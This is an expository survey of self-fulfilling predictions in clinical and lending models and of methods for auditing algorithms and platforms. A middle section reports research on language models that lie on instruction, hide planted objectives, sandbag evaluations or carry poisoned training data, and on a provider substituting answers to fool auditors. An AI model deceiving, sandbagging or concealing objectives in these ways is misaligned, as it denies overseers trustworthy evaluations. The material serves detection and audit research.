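The lender's prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely. For example, a navigation app may recommend an empty road, which its users then fill.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, distinguish two ways such a prophecy can come true. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder work, and the pupil learns more as a result. Or the teacher may only mark the pupil's essays more generously, which raises the grade without any extra learning. Police patrols can have the second effect if they record more crime wherever a model sends them. An auditor can tell the two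 apart only with a measure whose scoring the prediction does not affect, such as a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key.

The consequences can be fatal in intensive care. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), a heart-lung support machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is scarce and often causes complications. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival.

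The hospital's model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance of survival. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. Over the next five years they refuse it to all similar patients, fewer of whom survive, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO improved during those years until it could save a quarter of such patients, the hospital would have no treated cases to reveal the improvement.

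King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals". Normally, someone notices that a forecast was wrong and may look for the cause, but here the patient dies as predicted, so the forecast looks correct. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the data scientists can say they only made a forecast and the doctors can say they only acted on it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This can work if some doctors never saw the predictions or treated patients despite them. In the ECMO example, every recent patient below the cut-off went without treatment, so there are no uninfluenced outcomes to rely on.

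Balcarcel and colleagues suggest using models that predict survival under a specified treatment, so that doctors would see each patient's chance of survival with ECMO and without it. A patient whose chance rises from 0 to 9 percent with ECMO gains more than one whose chance rises from 60 to 65 percent, but a single survival forecast would rank the second patient far higher.

At least one of the two figures is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same person under a different decision. To estimate it, researchers need either a randomised trial or records of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

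Self-defeating predictions create the opposite problem, because their successes can count as false alarms. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If prompt treatment prevents the drop, the model seems to exaggerate the risk, and the hospital may stop using it. Recording how often doctors follow the alerts would help explain a fall in accuracy, which is more likely to be a sign of success if doctors usually follow them.

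### Accuracy and harm after deployment

A model can also harm patients while becoming better at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their example, a cancer centre has given radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage disease and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating the patients who were benefiting.

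Suppose a model predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. When everyone is treated, the model's AUROC is 0.60. If a new policy uses the predictions to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

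The AUROC can also fall when a model helps patients. For example, an alert might separate 100 patients with a 50 percent risk of deterioration from 100 with a 10 percent risk, in a hospital that previously treated neither group. If the hospital responds to the alert by treating the first group, and this lowers their risk to 10 percent, it prevents 40 deteriorations. The alert's AUROC nevertheless drops from 0.74 to 0.50, the score expected from random guessing.

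Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when each of these things happens. They assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that the model splits patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Deployment then changes the treatment of only one group. The AUROC rises if the outcomes of the two groups move apart and falls if they move closer together, so its meaning depends on which group changed:

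| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

This kind of harm can occur with ordinary treatments. Under the same assumptions, if a treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients likely to do well, the AUROC cannot fall. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. These results hold however accurate the model is on historical data, so a strong validation study before deployment does not protect against this harm.

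The assumption about past treatment is the least realistic, because doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. Suppose they used to treat half of each group, and a model leads them to treat all high-risk patients and no low-risk ones. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 50 to 40 percent in the high-risk group and from 30 to 10 percent in the low-risk group. With 100 patients in each group, bad outcomes rise from 65 to 70, and the AUROC falls. In the table, that fall means opposite things for hospitals that used to treat everyone and hospitals that used to treat no one, and neither row applies here. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation.

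Their other theorem is that if a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The prediction for a group equals both its old outcome rate and its new one, so the two rates must be the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. The theorem does not cover the lender's final model or the retrained ECMO model, because they match only the outcomes that followed deployment.

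The proof, given in full in a preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues, depends on each prediction belonging to a single group. In models with more features, different kinds of patients share a score, and benefits can cancel harms. Suppose 100 patients all have a 40 percent risk, and a new treatment lowers it to 20 percent for half of them and raises it to 60 percent for the rest. Forty patients still have a bad outcome, so the model stays calibrated even though the treatment changed every patient's risk. Even so, if a model is calibrated before and after deployment and the mix of scores is unchanged, deploying it did not change the total number of bad outcomes, unless something else shifted that number at the same time.

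Calling the model "useless" also goes too far if its purpose includes more than the outcome it predicts. If the cancer centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated. But a hundred patients would have avoided the side effects, as the centre wanted.

Even a calibrated prediction can lead a doctor to a worse decision. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a doctor uses a prediction to judge whether a treatment works, but is wrong about how much of it earlier patients received. The treatment can be thought of as a dose above or below the standard one, and the outcome as a score where higher is better. Based on a patient's condition alone, the expected score is 1, but the model predicts 2.

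Earlier patients received more than the standard dose, so the extra point is evidence that a higher dose helps. The doctor thinks those patients received less, concludes that a higher dose does harm and withholds it. Without the prediction, the doctor would have given the higher dose and the patient's outcome would have been one point better. Knowing the average dose in the training data would have prevented the mistake.

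### Assigning predictions at random

Comparing people who received high and low predictions cannot show whether the predictions affected them, because a good model gives different predictions to people who already differ. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random, which an organisation can do before it trains a model:

1. Toss a fair coin for each case to choose a prediction of 0 or 1.
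2. Let people act on the prediction, and record the outcome.
3. Use a standard statistical test to compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups.

The coin makes the groups alike on average in everything except the prediction, so a difference too large to be chance means that predictions influence outcomes. If the outcome occurs at rate a in one group and b in the other, the number of cases needed in each is about

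N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the threshold of the chi-squared test at the 5 percent significance level. For default rates of 10 and 20 percent, N is 98. This is a bare minimum, because the formula sets the expected test result exactly at the threshold, and the test would then miss the effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detection takes about 200 cases per group, and far more if the rates are closer together. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the number of cases available.

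Researchers found no dataset built to study whether predictions change outcomes, so they used one from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Treating position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome, they found an effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. The test can therefore run on real records, but an item's position on a page is not an actual forecast.

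Psychologists had used the same design much earlier. In an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968, all the children at an elementary school took an intelligence test, which their teachers believed could identify pupils about to "bloom". The researchers picked about 20 percent of the children at random and told the teachers that these pupils were about to bloom. When the children took the test again eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained significantly more than the others. Since the selection was random, the teachers' expectations were the likely cause.

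The experiment depended on deceiving the teachers, and many tests of this kind would also require deception. Doctors who knew that a forecast came from a coin flip would ignore it, so the test would find no effect even if they followed real forecasts closely. In the ECMO example, false forecasts would lead doctors to refuse the machine to patients it could save. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that such tests may be unethical or too expensive. They suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate where effects are subtle and nobody can test for them in another way. Randomly choosing which doctors see a real model's predictions avoids inventing forecasts, but it tests whether that model improves outcomes, which is a different question.

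A negative result is also weak evidence that a prediction has no influence. If a prediction helps half the people who receive it and harms the other half equally, their average outcome will be the same as that of people who don't receive it. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test cannot rule out an influence in such cases.

### Drift, gaming and Goodhart's law

Researchers call any change in data over time drift, whether or not the model caused it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts an ageing population, which would change a hospital's patients whatever software it used, with follow-up care prompted by a readmission forecast. Retraining lets a model adapt to drift from outside causes, but if the model's own predictions caused the drift, retraining may instead perpetuate the harm, as it did for the transplant patients.

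*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) reports that standard drift detectors can show that the data have changed but cannot distinguish between these causes. The paper introduces a detector designed to distinguish them and tests it on three datasets with artificially added feedback. The tests show that the detector can recognise effects of a known form, which is easier than finding effects of an unknown form in a working hospital.

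People can also game a score by changing the information it uses. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who altered features such as their number of open credit lines, which made them look safer without changing whether they would default. The researchers treat gaming as a special case of performativity, because the model still changes the data. Models of gaming usually start from what each person wants and how hard it is for them to change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the theory of performative prediction needs only a limit on how much the data change in response to the model, so it also covers people who don't know a model exists.

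Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict school success. The number of books is then a worse predictor of school success. Performativity can occur without such manipulation. Drivers who crowd onto a recommended road are only trying to get home, and travel time is still a good measure of how slow the road is. In the lending example, default still means the same thing, but more borrowers default.

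### When influence is the goal

Many organisations make predictions so that someone will prevent them from coming true. Some American school districts, for example, estimate each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low chances. In *Austinian model evaluation*, van Basshuysen (2023) offers a standard other than accuracy for such cases. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some utterances, such as promises, are neither true nor false but can succeed or fail at what the speaker is using them to do. Van Basshuysen argues that a model's purpose can likewise be to change the world, and that people should then judge the model by whether its use achieved that purpose.

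An auditor checking an algorithm against its stated purpose has to determine whether a predicted outcome was prevented or was never likely. Suppose a school's model predicts that 40 of 100 pupils will drop out, the school gives all 100 extra teaching, and 20 leave. The teaching may have kept 20 pupils in school, or the model may have predicted twice the true risk and the teaching may have had no effect. The forecast and the dropout figures are the same in both cases.

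In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) defends the common view that scientists should not deliberately use models to bring about changes they consider desirable, because doing so can override people's autonomy. Fybish and Susnjak report a middle position from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. He worries that welcoming a model's influence lets values undermine its credibility, but that trying to cancel that influence loses possible benefits.

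The lender's prediction of 0 has this credibility problem, since it leads to the fewest defaults but the lender knows it is false. The lender can avoid the conflict by forecasting the default rate at each interest rate and then choosing what to charge. At the lowest interest rate, the honest forecast is 10 percent. This works because the interest rate causes the defaults, and the lender can set it separately from the forecast. When the forecast itself changes what people do, as the teachers' expectations did, the forecast is harder to separate from its effect. A school that encourages a teacher by exaggerating a pupil's potential is misleading the teacher, even if the pupil does better.

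## Laboratory tests of how much access, data and computing an audit needs

An auditor can't tell whether a model's predictions help anyone by examining the model alone. Many audits address narrower questions, such as whether a model treats two groups alike or whether the answers it gives the auditor are genuine. Auditors and companies disagree about how much of the model an auditor must see to answer even these questions.

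Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit. Queries tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, and they don't reveal which part of a system produced an answer. For example, a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because of its training or because of a separate filter, which someone might later remove. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and can retrain the model briefly to look for abilities it doesn't normally show.

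Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but they point out that the same test works on any kind of model and that the company risks less by allowing it. They leave open when an audit needs more access. Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models awaiting release.

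### Simulated auditors

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments comparing the value of access with that of data and computing. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever an auditor can see of a model as input and outputs an answer to the audit question. The researchers know the right answers, so they can train the probe on some cases and score it on others.

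The lowest level of access covers only the model's final output. The next level adds the probabilities or raw score behind that output. Further levels add the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The tests measure data by the number of queries and computing by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

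Goyal and colleagues trained probes for every combination of access, data and computing, repeating each 64 times with different random choices. They then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from high access and little data to low access and a lot of data, an auditor can use more data to make up for having less access, or the reverse.

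### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

The first task was to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on made-up data and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training so that the gaps varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 of a classifier's outputs, half from each group.

Going from 4 answers to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap between the groups depends only on the final decisions, so seeing the hidden layers helps little, and the main difficulty is the small sample. If half of each group gets a favourable decision, an auditor who estimates the gap by counting decisions has a standard error of 50 percentage points with two cases per group and 10 points with fifty.

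A larger probe also cut the error by 2 to 10 points, but real fairness audits may not need the extra computing. The probe had to learn how to work out the gap between two groups' rates from descriptions of the cases and the distances between them. An auditor can subtract one rate from the other, which takes very little computing.

The second task concerned audit manipulation. A simulated provider either answered a query honestly or returned the classifier's answer to a different case. For the substitute, it picked the most similar case that the classifier decided the other way with similar confidence. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task, and the probe had to tell the genuine answers from the substituted ones.

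A probe that saw only final decisions did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever case produced it. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps the most information about which case the classifier really processed. With access to all of these, the average was still only about 0.69, though this includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. More queries helped up to about 100.

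The result also depends on how carefully the provider cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the provider took the most similar case with the opposite decision and ignored confidence. Such cases are close to the boundary between yes and no, so their raw scores were close to zero, and a probe with access to the score caught nearly all of them.

An auditor who sees only decisions can still catch a cheating provider by using a trusted second source or private labelled cases, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proposed. The probe had neither. Inspecting hidden layers would probably not expose a provider that ran a second, fairer model for the auditor, because that model's layers would match the question.

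### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. For example, when told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed the instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

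The table gives the average AUROC of the largest probes. Those without access to the model's hidden layers received the text of the replies and a summary of the probabilities the model gave to each word.

| Model audited | 3,000 replies, no hidden layers | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
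| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than having thirty times as much data. It helped far more than the extra data for Qwen, about as much for Gemma, and less for Mistral. If regulators base a rule about access on one model, it could therefore be wrong for another. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 replies, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes.

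All these probes were trained on a single kind of lie. With all the data and every layer, they averaged 0.99 on new examples of it but only 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the other kinds, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing something it knows. In another, the model deliberately picks a wrong answer to such a user's multiple-choice question, and the probes for Llama and Mistral scored only 0.49 and 0.47 on it. More data made probes with hidden layers slightly worse on other kinds of lie, on average. They may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive as much as the lie itself. An auditor worried about a chatbot that lies without instruction should expect results closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

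### Bargaining over access

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should set access, data and computing together, based on the question the audit is meant to answer. A lender that refuses to reveal its model could offer a fairness auditor several thousand extra queries, and the auditor would lose little. The same offer would barely help an auditor who sees only decisions and suspects that the lender is substituting answers. For lie detection, an auditor could ask for the layer nearest the output and let the company keep the rest private. For audits that need the whole model, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis on it without being able to copy the weights.

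These estimates of how much one resource can substitute for another are uncertain. Goyal and colleagues tested the first two tasks only on classifiers with five inputs, and they caution that their curves do not represent all audits. The lie experiment used labelled data. To label a reply a lie, someone must first establish what the model says when it isn't deceiving, and a company cannot provide that by allowing more queries. Each score is also a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method may exist. If someone invents a better way to read hidden layers, auditors who gave up access to them in exchange for more queries will have lost more than they thought.

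### Searching for planted flaws

Each of these probes was trained to look for a particular thing. Researchers can test a more open search with an audit game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask a team to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a language model. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team limited to queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison does not show how much each helped.

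Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a harder problem, which was to detect models that hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). The audit team received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Some of the five had harmless odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring internal activity, the team correctly identified one sandbagger but cleared the other and suspected all three honest models. Relying on the internal measurements would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team didn't trust them enough.

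The team then got 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for letting auditors retrain models. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a rise in performance did not prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time before trying this training on every model and test, and later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have exposed the second sandbagger. One team and a few models are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

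A larger experiment used an AI investigator, which can repeat the same audit many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the models' internals. It used a second AI to write many text fragments for the model to continue outside the chat format.

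No tool that read or altered the models' internals did as well. On the easiest models, such tools averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 for chat, but on models with stronger training against confession they did worse than chat. One tool, meant to make a model more honest, led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions. The choice of tool can matter a lot. In one model with an anti-regulation bias, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 and 14 with two internal tools, and 15 with each of the two best black-box tools. A more capable investigator might get more out of the internal tools. The researchers also warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

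Internal states were no better for finding sabotage in training data. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) added 10 to 50 bad examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, so that a model would insert chosen content whenever it did one type of task, such as writing verse. The auditor had to find that task among 141 candidates by looking for where the model differed most from its original version. Comparing next-word probabilities put the right task in the top three for 66 of 108 models, compared with 29 and 25 for two methods that used internal states. Sun and colleagues call their method black-box, but it needs the original model, and it needs word probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box access.

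Of these experiments, Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) is the closest to the hospital alert. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk of a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed copies. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

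Access to the weights hardly improved GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of two models, but neither model had a planted flaw, so Liu and Yang did not test whether weights help to find one. The flaws they planted in other models were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. The experiments therefore do not resolve Casper and colleagues' concern about unusual failures that nobody has thought to test for.

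False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60 percent failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, while 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems in the clean models than in the flawed ones, an average of 17.3 compared with 10.0. But it put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it, which would help a hospital decide what to check first.

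Liu and Yang also tested whether patterns in the clean models held in patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that doctors would not expect, and only 11 percent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen relationships. An auditor can therefore describe a model accurately without learning much about stroke. No doctor or lender acted on a model's output in any of these experiments, so the experiments cannot show how much access an auditor would need to tell whether using a model does any good.

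## Observing running platforms from outside and through released code

Laboratory researchers could control whether an auditor had access to a model's hidden layers, but an outsider auditing YouTube or TikTok usually sees only what any other visitor sees. The methods for such outside audits grew out of tests for racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed the audit study, which compares how people of different races fare when they look for a home. Researchers later sent employers matching CVs under different names.

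*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed a similar approach for internet platforms. Its first example was SABRE, a flight booking system owned by American Airlines, which often listed the airline's own flights first even when they were slower and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the regulator ordered the airline to disclose its ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

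Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs: reading a platform's code, asking users what they see, scraping pages automatically, running fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, sorted 62 audits into five similar categories, but replaced user surveys with the "carrier puppet", a fake user whose actions affect real users. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, renamed this "repurposing", because the auditor uses the platform's own tools for a new purpose. Of the 176 platform audits they reviewed, 87 scraped results without imitating any particular kind of user, 48 imitated particular kinds, 32 recruited people, 10 repurposed a platform's tools, and only one read code.

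### Scraping and research interfaces

To scrape a platform, an auditor writes a program that opens pages or enters searches, saves the results, and repeats this for other terms or places. A journalist at *The Atlantic* found 76,897 film categories on Netflix this way. Scraping is cheap, but it may breach a site's terms of service. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) also warns that each platform needs its own program, which a small change in page layout can break. Scraping without a user profile shows what the platform offers a visitor it has no data on, but not how it treats someone whose habits it has recorded or how many people saw a page.

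Some platforms let researchers request data through a programming interface (API), which is more convenient but lets the platform decide what researchers can see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured what these interfaces leave out. They ran one fake account on Instagram and one on TikTok during election campaigns, recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, and looked for the same posts through the official interfaces. They could retrieve about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts.

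The Instagram figure is largely out of date. At the time, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49 percent of the posts the fake account had seen. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude 2.5 percent.

Deletion probably explains most of the TikTok loss, since 23 percent of the posts had disappeared by early March 2025. Only 54 percent of the political posts were still online by then, compared with 79 percent of the others. An auditor who relies on the interface therefore mainly sees posts that neither the platform nor their authors removed. Some of the missing posts had more than a million plays.

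### Fake accounts

A sock-puppet audit studies personalisation with fake accounts. The usual steps are:

1. Create accounts that differ in one respect, such as age or politics.
2. Train each account by searching for, watching or liking suitable content.
3. Check that the platform has picked up the intended interest.
4. Record everything the platform recommends, and compare the accounts.

The auditor controls what each account does, so a consistent difference between otherwise identical accounts probably comes from the platform. It is difficult to make the accounts realistic without influencing the result. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers had to collect recommended videos without playing them, because TikTok treats playing a video as a sign of interest. Platforms also ban accounts they recognise as fake. Even a convincing account lacks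 the years of activity that a platform has recorded for a real person, and the Ada Lovelace Institute calls such accounts at best a proxy for real users.

### Real users and their data

*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that auditors can overcome the shortcomings of sock puppets by observing real users. One way is to pay people to carry out set tasks. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) mentions a study that hired workers online to look for price discrimination on shopping sites. Bandy describes another study, of 350 Dutch users and 27 political or social searches, which found no substantial differences due to personalisation.

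Auditors need real users for some questions, such as whether the interests a company infers about people match their actual interests, because a fake account has no interests of its own to compare. In another study Bandy reviewed, users checked the interests that Google, Facebook and two other companies had inferred about them, and rated only 27 percent as strongly relevant. However, recruiting enough people is expensive, and they may vary in more ways than the auditor intends.

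In data donation, people share records of their ordinary use, such as their search history or the pages a browser extension saves as they scroll. These records are a more reliable guide to what reached people than their memories. But the auditor has not assigned users to conditions, so if poorer users see worse job advertisements, the cause could be the platform or their own searches. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and people with debts or an illness may be the least willing to share. If a donated history contains only links, some posts will be gone before the auditor opens them.

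A repurposing audit can observe real users without recruiting them. The auditor buys two advertisements, perhaps for different jobs, aims them at the same audience at the same time, and compares the share of women among the people who see each. This measures only how the platform distributes the auditor's own advertisements, and the people who see them never agreed to take part.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

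European law forbids platforms from using profiling to choose advertisements for users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used sock puppets to test whether TikTok complies. The law counts a video as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, TikTok receives nothing and the ban does not apply.

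The researchers created pairs of accounts with the same sex and interest, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. All connected through German internet addresses in December 2025. The accounts spent a day searching for their assigned interest and watching, liking and saving matching videos. For the next ten days, both accounts in a pair scrolled through TikTok's main feed for an hour a day at the same time. A language model judged from each video's description whether it matched the interest. The account watched, liked and saved matching videos and skipped the rest.

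A second model examined three frames from every video to identify commercial content and its topic. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model about the type of content in roughly 90 percent of cases. They dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds contained a lot of AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics, which both the model and the researchers found hard to classify. The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial:

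| Interest and age of account | Paid advertisements | Of these, on its interest | Other commercial videos | Of these, on its interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 21 | 1 | 148 | 136 |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | 2 | 240 | 154 |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | 58 | 233 | 214 |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | 3 | 44 | 41 |
| Gaming, 21 | 208 | 49 | 93 | 82 |

Some videos would match an account's interest by chance, so Solarova and colleagues subtracted the share of videos on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For example, 88.9 percent of the 17-year-old fitness fan's other commercial videos were about fitness, compared with 5.2 percent for the other two minors. The difference, about 84 percentage points, is the "profiling effect", which ranged from 84 to 93 points across the three minors. Most of these videos were not labeled as commercial.

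Solarova and colleagues note that this is five to eight times the effect for paid advertisements shown to adults. A closer comparison is the effect for commercial videos shown to adults that were not paid advertisements, which was 60 to 87 points. TikTok matched such videos to interests at both ages. Each account had liked and saved everything on its topic, so a recommender that treats commercial videos like any others would produce much the same result. The audit shows that minors receive personalised commercial content that the ban doesn't cover, but not that TikTok singles them out for it.

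The researchers also conclude that TikTok's paid advertising complies with the ban. This conclusion rests on less evidence, because the three minors saw only 28 paid advertisements between them. The effect was minus 24 points for the beauty account and plus 33 for the gaming account, and the fitness account received no paid advertisements.

### Algorithm or choice on YouTube

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined fake accounts that follow recommendations with records of what people watched. Fake accounts show where recommendations lead, but not what a person would have watched otherwise. Viewing records omit what YouTube offered them.

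They started with desktop browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. From these they chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 of them centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. In early 2023 they ran four bots for each history:

1. All four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about each.
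2. One bot continued with the next 60 videos the person had watched.
3. The other three watched 60 videos that YouTube recommended. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers compared the political slant of the videos, using a score for each channel.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that followed the real person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

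In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. The design rules out the simple claim that anyone who keeps clicking on the next video drifts to the extremes. But the real people had also been receiving recommendations, so their histories reflect both their tastes and what YouTube had offered them. A far-right viewer might also pick the most extreme of 30 suggestions, while the bots took the first or a random one. A recommender could feed an existing taste this way even if its average suggestion is milder than what the person watches. The results also don't apply to YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to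 recommend less borderline content.

### From a few accounts to millions of users

TikTok has 169 million monthly users in the European Union, but Solarova and colleagues analysed only six accounts. The audit of TikTok comment sections used 25 accounts, with about 60 recommended videos each. Larger audits take a lot of work. Hosseinmardi and colleagues created more than 150 Google accounts, and their bots watched an estimated 811,356 minutes of video, about a year and a half.

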